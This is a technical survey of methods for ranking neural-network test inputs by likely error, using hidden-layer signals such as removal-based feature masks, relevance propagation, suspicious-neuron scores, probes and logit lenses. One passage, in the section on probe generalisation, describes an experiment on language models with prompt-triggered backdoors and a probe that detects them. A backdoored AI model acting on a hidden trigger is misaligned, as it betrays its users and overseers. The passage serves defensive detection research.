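NSS does not use the weights that connect a neuron to the labels. A tester who includes those weights can calculate which label a neuron supports. A neuron's contribution to a label is how much it raises or lowers that label's score.

In the last hidden layer, a neuron's contribution to a label is its activation multiplied by its weight to that label. The table shows three neurons in a network that chooses between "cat" and "horse".

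| Neuron | Activation | Weight to cat | Weight to horse | Contribution to cat | Contribution to horse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The network predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.69. Neuron 1 has the highest activation, but it adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice. Neuron 2 has the lowest activation, yet without it the scores would be 1.0 for cat and 1.8 for horse, and the network would predict "horse". Neuron 3 raises the score for cat but raises the score for horse more, so it lowers the probability of "cat".

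Rescaling a neuron does not change the product. If we multiply neuron 2's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the activation becomes 10 and the weights become 0.12 and −0.04, but the contributions are still 1.2 and −0.4. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing, which solves a problem that dividing by each neuron's average activation did not.

The difference between the two contributions is more informative than either one alone. If we add 1 to both of neuron 1's outgoing weights, its contribution to each label rises from 0.4 to 4.4, but the difference is still 0 and the probabilities stay the same.

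Contributions explain a prediction but do not show whether it is right, so ranking test inputs also requires knowing which contributions are typical of correct predictions or which tend to accompany errors.

### Neurons in earlier layers

A neuron in an earlier layer affects the labels only through the neurons that follow it, and a ReLU can block its signal on the way. Multiplying its activation by its outgoing weights gives its effect on the next layer, not on the labels. Testers can use one of three other methods:

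- **Removal:** set the neuron's activation to zero, run the remaining layers again, and see how much the label's score or probability falls.
- **Gradients:** calculate how fast the label's score changes with the neuron's activation, and multiply this rate by the activation.
- **Relevance propagation:** start with the label's score and divide it among the neurons of the layer before, then divide each neuron's share among the layer before that, and so on.

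All three pass the rescaling test, but their values can differ. Suppose neurons D and E both have an activation of 3 and feed a neuron that computes max(0, D + E − 5), which is 1. Removing either neuron lowers this output to 0, so each has a contribution of 1. The gradient for each neuron is 1, so the gradient times the activation is 3. Relevance propagation divides the output of 1 equally, giving each neuron 0.5.

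Removal measures an actual change in the network's output, but it requires a separate run for every neuron. The other two methods can cover all the neurons in one backward pass.

### FAST: switching off unusual support

FAST uses removal to find features that a label does not normally need. A feature here is one neuron, or one filter in a convolutional layer, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image. The method has four steps:

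1. For each label c, collect training examples that the network classifies correctly with a probability of at least about 0.9.
2. Set one feature to zero and measure how much the average probability of c falls over these examples. This fall is the feature's contribution to c. Repeat for every feature in the chosen layer.
3. Make a mask for each label, which is a list with a 0 for the features that contribute least and a 1 for all the others.
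4. For each test input, take the label the network predicts, multiply the hidden activations by that label's mask, and run the remaining layers again. Apply an ordinary output-based score, such as DeepGini, to the new probabilities.

For example, suppose a network predicts "cat" for a cat and for a horse, scoring "cat" 4 points higher than "horse" both times. Both predictions have a probability of 0.98 and a DeepGini score of 0.04. For the cat, the lead comes from features that usually support "cat". For the horse, 3 of the 4 points come from a feature that hardly responds to ordinary cats. Because this feature usually contributes little to "cat", the mask switches it off. The probability stays at 0.98 for the cat but falls to 0.73 for the horse, which raises the horse's DeepGini score to 0.39 and moves it towards the front of the ranking.

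Chen and colleagues tested FAST on eight image classifiers, using clean images and images with corruptions such as noise and blur. The table gives average APFD as a percentage. Random dropout runs the network 50 times with randomly chosen activations switched off and averages the probabilities.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 81.83 | 70.97 |
| Random dropout | 82.32 | 71.22 |
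| DeepGini | 82.95 | 71.18 |
| Nearest neighbour smoothing | 83.87 | 72.39 |
| FAST | 85.43 | 73.61 |

FAST was the best method in 15 of the 16 comparisons. On average, its APFD was 3.19% (about 2.5 points) higher than that of output-based scores and 1.78% (about 1.4 points) higher than that of nearest neighbour smoothing. The advantage was larger for testers with small budgets, who would find about 14% more errors with FAST than with output-based scores and 8% more than with smoothing. It was smaller for inputs other than images, where FAST raised DeepGini's APFD from 69.65 to 70.47 on film reviews and from 88.49 to 89.40 on spoken commands.

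The choice of features matters, since random dropout did no better than DeepGini. Chen and colleagues also chose the 5% of features to switch off at random, or by their average activation, how often they were active, how much they varied, or their gradients. Measuring each feature's contribution by removing it gave the best rankings overall, and some of the alternatives did worse than random choice. This is direct evidence that a feature's activation is a poor guide to its influence on the prediction.

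Results also depend on the layer. Chen and colleagues compared an early, a middle and a late layer in four networks, and the late layer always gave the best results. In early layers, FAST sometimes produced a worse ranking than the output-based score alone, probably because switching off basic features also disrupted correct predictions.

The tester must also decide how many features to switch off. Rankings generally improved as the mask removed up to about 5% of features, but became worse when it removed many more, because it then blocked information needed for correct predictions. Chen and colleagues recommend 3% to 10%, but the best value varies between networks, and a tester without labels cannot check it on the test inputs.

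FAST took about two minutes to rank 10,000 images, compared with six minutes for nearest neighbour smoothing and less than five seconds for output-based scores. Most of FAST's time went into making the masks, which a tester does only once per network. The tester also needs labelled examples and access to a hidden layer.

### When the predicted label is wrong

FAST chooses its mask by the predicted label, so a horse that the network mistakes for a cat gets the cat mask. In the example above, this exposes the error because the mask removes features that supported the wrong prediction but that the network doesn't need to recognize ordinary cats. But if the horse activates the same features as a real cat, the mask keeps them and the network remains confident.

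The cat mask can even remove evidence that the photograph shows a horse. In the three-neuron network, switching off neuron 3 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.69 to 0.83. If neuron 3 also slightly lowers the probability of "cat" for ordinary cats, its contribution to "cat" is negative. FAST switches off the neurons with the lowest contributions, so neuron 3 would be among the first it switches off. If the photograph shows a horse, this would make the wrong prediction look safer. The good average results suggest that this is not the usual effect, but a method that kept features with negative contributions might do better.

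Chen and colleagues designed FAST to find high-confidence errors, but their main results count all errors together. These results therefore do not show how many of the additional errors the network made with high confidence.

### Tracing a prediction back through the network

Relevance propagation can measure the contributions of every layer without removing neurons one at a time. Neuron j receives a share of the relevance R of each neuron k in the next layer, in proportion to its activation a multiplied by the connecting weight w:

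Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

The full formula also has a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the last hidden layer, the result equals activation times weight. For the photograph in the first table, the formula divides the score of 2.2 for "cat" into 0.4, 1.2 and 0.6. The total stays at 2.2 as the calculation moves back through the layers.

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, used relevance to improve on neuron coverage. They objected that a highly active neuron may support a label other than the correct one, and that coverage counts it anyway. Their method, DeepImportance, adds up each neuron's relevance over the training inputs and keeps the most relevant neurons in a layer, usually between 6 and 12. It then groups each neuron's activations on the training data into clusters, such as low, medium and high. Importance-driven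 coverage is the share of possible combinations of these clusters that a test set reaches:

importance-driven coverage = (combinations reached) / (all combinations)

Three neurons with two clusters each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A test set that reaches six of them has a coverage of 75%.

For LeNet-5 with eight important neurons, the original MNIST test images reached 28.0% of the combinations. Adding images with random noise, nearly all of which the network classified correctly, raised coverage to 29.1%. Adding images from four attacks raised it to between 31.8% and 32.3%. The measure is therefore more sensitive to attacked images than to harmless noise, but the experiment did not test whether it is sensitive to ordinary errors.

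Like the older coverage measures, importance-driven coverage leaves most inputs tied. Each input reaches exactly one combination, and with six important neurons the networks had only 64 to 486 combinations.

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) identifies the neurons that are important for each prediction. In every layer, it selects neurons with positive relevance, from highest to lowest, until they account for more than a chosen share α of the predicted label's score. The selected neurons form the input's critical decision path. For the photograph in the first table, the score for "cat" is 2.2. If α is 0.8, the neurons must account for more than 1.76, so the path contains neurons 2 and 3, whose contributions add up to 1.8.

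To check that these paths matter, Xie and colleagues switched off the neurons on each path and then, separately, all the other neurons. In a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10 with α at 0.8, the paths contained an average of 13.3% of the neurons in each layer. Switching them off changed every prediction, while switching off the other neurons changed 1.5% of predictions. In a network for ten classes of ImageNet photographs, the paths contained 52% of the neurons, and switching off the others changed 14% of predictions.

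Neuron path coverage compares a test input's path with typical paths for its predicted label. Xie and colleagues divide the training paths for each label into clusters and merge each cluster into one typical path, keeping only the neurons that appear on most of its paths. They then measure the overlap in each layer:

overlap = (neurons on both paths) / (neurons on either path)

If the input's path contains neurons 2 and 3 and the typical path contains neurons 1 and 2, the overlap is 1/3. Xie and colleagues divide the range of possible overlaps into 200 sections and count how many sections a test set reaches. A second version replaces the overlap with the distance between activations along the path.

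The overlap-based version distinguished between test sets of equal size that contained different numbers of natural errors. This is better evidence than the older coverage measures have, but it still concerns whole test sets. A tester could rank individual inputs from lowest overlap to highest, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

Such a ranking would miss some errors. Xie and colleagues distinguish inputs that follow an unfamiliar path from those that follow a familiar path to the wrong label, such as an image of a dog whose path resembles that of a cat image. The second kind would appear safe, as it would with surprise scores.

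Relevance to one label can also be misleading. Neuron 3 is on the path for "cat" because it adds 0.6 to the "cat" score, but it adds 1.4 to the "horse" score. Starting the calculation from the difference between the two scores would show that neuron 3 counts against the prediction.

### Suspicious neurons

A tester who has some labelled errors can look for neurons that are active more often when the network is wrong. Software engineers find bugs with a similar method, spectrum-based fault localisation, which flags lines of code that run often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones.

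Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied this method to neurons. They count a neuron as active if its activation exceeds a threshold, and record four numbers:

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | a | b |
| Neuron inactive | c | d |

They then use one of three formulas, all taken from software debugging, to calculate how suspicious the neuron is:

- Tarantula = [a / (a + c)] / [a / (a + c) + b / (b + d)]
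- Ochiai = a / √((a + c)(a + b))
- D* = a³ / (b + c)

Suppose the network gets 20 of 100 inputs wrong. Neuron F is active for 15 of the 20 errors and 20 of the 80 correct predictions. Neuron G is active for 5 errors and 2 correct predictions. Tarantula gives F a score of 0.75 and G a score of 0.91, so G is more suspicious. Ochiai gives F 0.57 and G 0.42, and D* gives F 135 and G about 7, so both formulas put F first. Tarantula favours a neuron that is rarely active during correct predictions, even if it is active for few errors.

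The formulas also give different results on real networks. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compared Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel. Ochiai and Barinel often flagged the same neurons, while Tarantula flagged different ones, particularly in convolutional networks.

*TPFL* (Tao, Tao and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a ranking method. It uses its own measure of suspicion to find neurons linked to wrong decisions, then ranks an input early if it strongly activates them. Tao and colleagues report that TPFL performed better overall than most existing ranking methods in tests on eight networks and three datasets. It also works for regression networks, which predict a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a label. DeepGini cannot rank inputs for these networks because they produce no label probabilities.

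This approach only correlates a neuron's activity with whether the network's prediction is right or wrong, not with a particular label such as "cat" or "horse". If a network often misclassifies horses, a neuron that responds to horses will be active during many errors. It will look suspicious even if it helps the network recognise the horses it gets right, and a ranking based on it would put all horses near the front. Eniser and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing each class separately.

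They also tested whether suspicious neurons affect predictions, by slightly altering correctly classified images to make these neurons more active. In one MNIST network, raising the activations of the ten neurons that Tarantula found most suspicious lowered accuracy on these images to 23%, compared with 75% for ten random neurons. D* worked equally well there, but on the CIFAR-10 networks it did about as well as random choice. The experiment shows that deliberately raising the activations of some suspicious neurons can cause errors, but not that these neurons cause the network's ordinary errors.

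Spectrum-based scores with a fixed threshold fail the rescaling test for the same reason as activation coverage.

### ActGraph: learning which patterns accompany errors

ActGraph also learns from known errors, but it combines activations with the weights between neurons. It treats the last four layers of the network as a graph, in which neurons are points and weights are the links between them. *ActGraph* describes the following steps:

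1. Scale the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1, and do the same for the weights between each pair of layers.
2. Multiply each neuron's activation by the sum of its incoming weights: nᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wⱼᵢ.
3. Combine these values with the activations and weights of the layer before: gᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼᵢnⱼ.
4. Keep the g values for the last two layers, and use them to train a ranking model on labelled validation images. The model learns to predict whether the network classified each image correctly.

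The g values contain information from several layers, but they don't measure a neuron's contribution to a label. Scaling the weights removes their signs, which makes it hard to tell a neuron that counts against a label from one that has no effect on it. In the three-neuron network, the weights run from −0.4 to 1.2, so neuron 2's weight of −0.4 to "horse" becomes 0, while a weight of 0 would become 0.25. The g values also fail the rescaling test, because scaling a whole layer at once does not remove the effect of one neuron's units.

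The ranking model can learn that high values of a neuron often accompany mistakes, without information about whether those values support a label such as "cat". It consists of many small decision trees, which can learn, for example, that a value suggests a mistake only when another value is low.

The table shows how well each method ranked the first 100 images, averaged over four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A perfect ranking scores 1. The "plain activations" method uses the output probabilities and the last hidden layer without the graph.

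| Test images | DeepGini | PRIMA | Plain activations | ActGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Rotated, shifted or flipped | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Attacked by changing a few pixels | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Attacked to produce confident errors | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

ActGraph does much better than DeepGini when an attack produces confident errors. The two are about equal on unaltered images, with DeepGini slightly ahead over the whole ranking (0.884 to 0.879). ActGraph's advantage over plain activations suggests that the graph adds useful information, although some of the advantage may come from using more layers.

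The results on altered images may also overstate how well ActGraph recognises errors. For these tests, the ranking model learned from normally classified images and altered images that the network got wrong. It could therefore do well by detecting the alteration, without learning to tell wrong predictions from right ones.

A second experiment mixed unaltered, rotated and attacked images, but usually trained the ranking model on only one of these types. Across all types of training data, ActGraph averaged 0.90 on the first 100 images, compared with 0.85 for PRIMA and 0.79 for DeepGini. ActGraph still averaged 0.92 when the ranking model was trained only on errors on unaltered images. This is better evidence that the patterns it learns are not specific to one kind of alteration.

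ActGraph needs examples of the network's errors, and an accurate network makes few. The MNIST network was 99.2% accurate, so 10,000 validation images would contain only about 80 errors, and these had to be repeated to give the ranking model 1,000 examples. *ActGraph* reports that results on mixed images were fairly stable with 500 to 2,000 training examples and generally improved with more data. ActGraph took about four minutes on average to rank 10,000 images, compared with one or two seconds for DeepGini and more than three hours for PRIMA.

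## Can a hidden layer be made to give a label of its own?

A tester can train a small classifier, called a probe, to turn a hidden layer's activations into a probability for every label. This is more direct than ActGraph, which does not connect activations to particular labels. The tester can then compare the probe's most likely label with the label the network predicts.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the simplest kind, a linear probe:

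p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector of activations in the layer, W contains a weight for each pair of neuron and label, and b contains a constant for each label. The network's final layer does the same calculation on the last hidden layer, so a linear probe is like a second final layer attached earlier in the network. To train the probe, the tester runs labelled examples through the network, records the activations, and adjusts W and b, but not the network's own weights, so that the probe predicts the true labels.

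Training the probe also deals with the arbitrary scale of hidden neurons. If we multiply a neuron's activation by 10 and retrain the probe, its weights for that neuron can shrink by a factor of 10 to give the same probabilities. The match is exact only if training does not penalise large weights.

### How accuracy changes with depth

Alain and Bengio trained probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 16 blocks of layers.

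| Position of the probe | Share of photographs the probe got wrong |
|---|---|
| Input | 99% |
| After block 1 | 94% |
| After block 7 | 76% |
| After block 13 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 31% |

The error fell at almost every block, although the network was trained only to improve its final output. Later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on, so they cannot contain more information about the input photograph, but they can arrange that information in a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio compare this to a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph.

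Some of the improvement may come from how they prepared the activations. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel (the output of one filter across the image) to a single number. The probe after block 1 therefore had 256 inputs, and the one after block 16 had 2,048.

A probe that is wrong 94% of the time will disagree with the network about nearly every photograph, whether or not the network is right. Disagreement helps rank inputs only in layers where the probe is reasonably accurate, so a ranking method has to choose which layers to use or give them different weights.

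### Dissector: does support grow with depth?

A network can reach the right answer in a hidden layer and then change it to a wrong one. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) credits this finding to Kaya and colleagues, who called it overthinking. The finding suggests that a conflict between a hidden layer and the output is a warning sign.

Dissector looks for such conflicts by training small classifiers on several hidden layers. According to ACM SIGSOFT's *ICSE '20* (2020), the collected abstracts of a software engineering conference, a network should become more confident from layer to layer when it can handle an input, and would probably produce confused guesses along the way when it can't. Dissector uses the two highest label probabilities at each layer and weights the layers along a linear, logarithmic or exponential curve.

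A simple score with the same components shows how this approach can separate two predictions with identical outputs. A network predicts "cat" for photographs U and V, with output probabilities of 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for horse both times. DeepGini gives both a score of 0.095. The table shows the probability of "cat" at three hidden layers, followed by the probability of the most likely other label.

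| Photograph | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.5, rival 0.3 | 0.6, rival 0.2 | 0.9, rival 0.1 |
| V | 0.2, rival 0.6 | 0.3, rival 0.6 | 0.8, rival 0.2 |

At each layer, we divide the probability of "cat" by the sum of the two numbers. This gives 0.63, 0.75 and 0.90 for U, and 0.25, 0.33 and 0.80 for V. If the layers have weights of 1, 2 and 3, the weighted averages are 0.80 for U and 0.55 for V. V ranks first because it has less support.

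V may still be a cat. An unusual pose could make it resemble a horse in the early layers, and the later layers may have corrected this. Giving later layers more weight reduces such false warnings, but it also makes the score more like the output.

According to its abstract, Dissector separated inputs the network could handle from those it could not with an average AUROC of 0.89, and added 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per input. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, object that Dissector gives no rule for choosing the threshold at which an input counts as suspicious, but ranking needs no threshold. Building the classifiers is a bigger obstacle. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, report that this work is manual and very slow, and that Dissector mainly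 suits image models.

### SelfChecker: which label does each layer resemble?

SelfChecker, from Xiao and colleagues' 2021 paper, reads labels from hidden layers without training probes. For each layer and label, it estimates how densely the activations of training examples with that true label are clustered, using the same bell curves as the surprise score LSA. Unlike LSA, which considers only the predicted label, SelfChecker compares the densities for all labels and takes the label with the highest density as the layer's inferred label.

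Xiao and colleagues give an example of a network with three convolutional layers that classifies handwritten digits. For an image of a 3, the labels inferred from the layers are 3, 3 and 2, and the network predicts 3. Two of the three layers match the prediction, so SelfChecker raises no alarm. For an image of a 6, the inferred labels are 1, 6 and 6, but the network predicts 1. Only one layer matches, so SelfChecker raises an alarm and can suggest 6 as the correct answer.

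In larger networks, SelfChecker uses only some of the layers. For each predicted label, it tries every combination of layers on labelled validation images and keeps the one that gives the most accurate alarms. A network with 16 layers has 65,535 combinations. A second set of layers then produces the suggested answer, and SelfChecker cancels the alarm if this answer matches the network's prediction.

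Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of image dataset and network. On average, it raised an alarm for 60.6% of wrong predictions and 2.0% of correct ones. Dissector caught almost as many errors (60.1%) but raised false alarms for 7.7% of correct predictions. The share of errors SelfChecker caught ranged from 42% on Fashion-MNIST to 84% on CIFAR-100. Each check took about 35 milliseconds, so checking 10,000 images would take roughly six minutes.

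Pinconschi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the only network that came with the released code, a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 1,955 of 10,000 images wrong. SelfChecker raised 1,490 alarms, and 1,251 of them were for real errors. Labelling only those 1,490 images would give a fault detection rate of 84% and find 64% of all the errors. The same number of images chosen at random would contain about 291 errors.

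These results do not show whether SelfChecker is better than DeepGini, because Xiao and colleagues did not compare SelfChecker with any output-based score. They considered output probabilities unreliable because 75% of a VGG-16 network's wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had a top probability above 70%. But output-based scores can still rank inputs well if correct predictions have even higher probabilities, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found.

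SelfChecker would also need changes before it could rank inputs. Its alarm is either on or off, so all flagged images tie. The share of layers that match the prediction is a finer score, but with five layers it can take only six values. Comparing the densities would break most ties. Pinconschi and colleagues could not extract the alarms for individual images from the released code, which gave only overall results.

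Both methods can miss an error when the hidden layers support the same wrong label as the output. In the repeated experiment, SelfChecker raised no alarm for 704 errors.

### The logit lens: reusing a language model's output layer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its layers repeatedly update a vector for each position in the text, and a final matrix, W_U, converts the last version of this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the vector h at an earlier layer:

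scores at layer ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

If a language model classifies news stories by answering "sport" or "politics", a tester could follow the scores of these two words from layer to layer. This requires neither training nor labels.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a workshop with philosophy students. One student entered the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. The lens showed "steward" ranked highly before the final layer, which gave "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

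The lens can mislead because earlier layers may store information in a different format from the one W_U uses. For example, W_U might use the first value of a two-value vector as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome". If the vector is (1, 3) at an earlier layer and the remaining layers swap the two values, the model answers "Paris" with scores of 3 and 1, but the lens shows "Rome" at the earlier layer. A tester would mistake this change of format for a conflict between the earlier layer and the output.

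The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix A and a vector c for each layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U(A_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ)

In the example, A would learn to swap the two values. Training adjusts A and c so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. This requires no true labels, but it also teaches the lens to predict the model's mistakes. Barez and colleagues warn that the results may resemble the final output and hide the steps before it. A probe trained on true labels may be more useful for finding errors, because it isn't trained to match the model's wrong answers.

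The model may not use a word even if it was decoded correctly. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite the top word at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top word. Researchers can test what a vector does by copying it into another run of the model and seeing whether the answer changes, a method called activation patching. In one example, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Copying that vector into a sentence about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", which the top word alone would not have predicted.

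The Jacobian lens, a method from 2026, accounts for later layers by measuring how small changes in a vector affect the final layer on average. Barez and colleagues report that it works best from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The decoded words are noisy before that range and mostly repeat the output after it.

Language models sometimes give wrong answers even when their hidden layers contain the right one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked twelve open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear probes could recover the correct count from early and middle layers. Activation patching suggested that parts of the last layers lowered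 the score of the correct answer. A mismatch between a probe's result and the model's output would be a useful warning of such errors, although a tester can count letters more reliably with a short program.

### Probes that predict whether the answer is wrong

If a probe predicts a label, the tester has to compare that label with the network's answer to get a risk score. An error probe directly estimates the probability that the network is wrong, because the tester trains it on examples of the network's right and wrong answers.

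Pinconschi and colleagues adapted Prophecy for this purpose. It trains a decision tree on each layer to predict whether the network is right, then takes a majority vote of the trees. ConfidNet adds a small network to an existing image classifier and trains it to estimate the probability of the true label. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, ConfidNet caught 54% of errors. They attribute its limited performance to a shortage of errors to learn from, because a trained network gets few of its own training images wrong. Label probes avoid this problem because they can learn from every labelled image.

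A linear error probe can also fail to pick out the inputs most likely to be wrong. In a network with two labels, mistakes are most likely when the scores are close. Suppose the score for "cat" minus the score for "horse" is −4 for a confident horse, 0 for an unsure case and 4 for a confident cat. This difference is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. A linear probe that relied on it could rank either the horse or the cat as most likely to be wrong, but never the unsure case, while a probe with its own hidden layer could rank the unsure case first.

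For language models, Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (2023) uses a probe of this more flexible kind. The probe learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations on them. When the statement is the model's own answer, predicting whether it is true amounts to predicting whether the model has made a mistake.

Semantic entropy probes don't need labelled errors. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. The probe learns to predict this variation from the hidden activations, so once trained it doesn't need the extra answers. The probe will probably miss errors that the model repeats every time.

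### Do error probes work on other datasets?

A tester may want to rank one set of inputs using labelled errors from another. Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested how well error probes trained on a language model's hidden activations generalise across datasets. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that the probes showed only limited additional generalisation over a baseline that uses the model's output scores.

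An experiment by Li, Ma and Wang suggests one reason. They asked language models for the catalogue numbers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier given only the numbers in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.98. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were fake. A probe on the activations for those numbers could learn the same thing without detecting any uncertainty in the model, and would then be of little use for a different catalogue.

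On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where less of this kind of help was available, hidden activations improved error detection more, but the gain over a strong output-based classifier was still modest.

Some probes do transfer well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models in which a trigger in the prompt activated a backdoor. The researchers took pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other:

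u = average h for "yes" − average h for "no"

The score for a new prompt was h·u, the sum of the products of the matching values. This score detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the dialogues contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that triggered and normal prompts produced very different activations, so many directions would have separated them. Activations may differ less for ordinary errors, particularly those the network makes because an input resembles the wrong class.

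### Does the probe reveal what the network uses?

A probe learns from labels, so it may learn to do the task itself. Alain and Bengio trained probes to classify handwritten digits from the layers of a network whose weights were still random, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% between the input and the later layers. High probe accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned.

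Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to address this problem. The researcher gives the inputs random labels, so that there is no real pattern to find, and trains the same kind of probe on them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also gets 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it could have memorised most of the answers. A probe that gets 95% on parts of speech and 60% on random labels has a selectivity of 35 points, which is better evidence that the activations contain information about parts of speech.

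Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks, because no word appeared in both their training and test data. The probe therefore could not have memorised the answers for the test words, but it might still have learned to count by adding up information about individual letters.

Control tasks also cannot show whether the network uses the information. Later layers may ignore something that a probe can easily read. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the probe's direction w from the activations:

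h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). The researcher runs the rest of the network with h′ and checks whether its answers get worse. If they do, the removed information probably mattered. Even if they don't, the network may have used that information, because another part of the activations may contain a copy.

These doubts matter less for ranking than for explanation. A tester needs a score that ranks errors first, and can check this on a labelled sample without knowing whether the network uses the same information. Barez and colleagues make the same argument about detecting backdoors. A probe that has learned the task itself can still help, because it acts as a second classifier whose mistakes may differ from the network's. In that case, though, a separate classifier may work better. Bao and colleagues got their largest gains by using another network to find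 similar images.

Explaining why a network gave a wrong answer takes stronger evidence than a probe's label. If a probe finds "horse" in layer 2 and the network outputs "cat", the network may have identified the horse and lost that result in later layers, or the probe may have computed "horse" from details that the network never combined. A developer who assumes the first explanation might try to repair the later layers when the fault lies earlier.

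## How much do internal signals add to the output?

A hidden-layer score can rank errors well and still be useless to a tester who has the output probabilities, because the two may contain the same information. The network computes its output from the last hidden layer, so a flexible probe on that layer can do well just by learning to recompute the network's confidence. What matters to the tester is the added gain:

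added gain = AUROC(output and hidden signals) − AUROC(output signals only)

Suppose a network gets three of six inputs wrong. In the table, X and Y are two risk scores taken from hidden activations.

| Input | Prediction | Output score | X | Y | Output + X | Output + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
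| 4 | right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | right | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | right | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1 |

X is the better score by itself, but its added gain is 0 because it ranks the inputs in the same order as the output. Y alone is barely better than chance, yet its added gain is 0.33 because it gives a high score to input 3, the high-confidence error. Real scores are rarely this easy to combine, so researchers usually train a small classifier to combine them and measure the AUROC on inputs the classifier has not seen. With a gain of 0.03, the combined score correctly orders three more of every 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

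Most studies of test input ranking do not measure how much internal signals add to the output. They compare internal scores with output scores, so a tester can learn from them which to choose but not whether to use both.

### Output scores usually win a direct comparison

Weiss and Tonella made such a comparison with 32,200 trained models. They used four datasets, each with an ordinary test set and a second one that also contained corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typos. Because chance affects training, they repeated every experiment 100 times with newly trained networks. The table shows APFD as a percentage for five of their 39 methods.

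| Test set | Strong activation coverage | MDSA | DSA | DeepGini | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.3 | 89.9 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| MNIST, corrupted | 70.4 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.7 | 64.3 | 76.7 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 59.6 | 64.3 | 71.5 | 72.4 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 61.2 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 49.9 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
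| Film reviews | 51.3 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Film reviews, corrupted | 50.0 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 68.9 |

DeepGini beat DSA, the best of the surprise scores, on all eight test sets, by 0.9 to 18 points. Ranking an MNIST test set took about one second with DeepGini, one minute with MDSA and almost 18 minutes with DSA.

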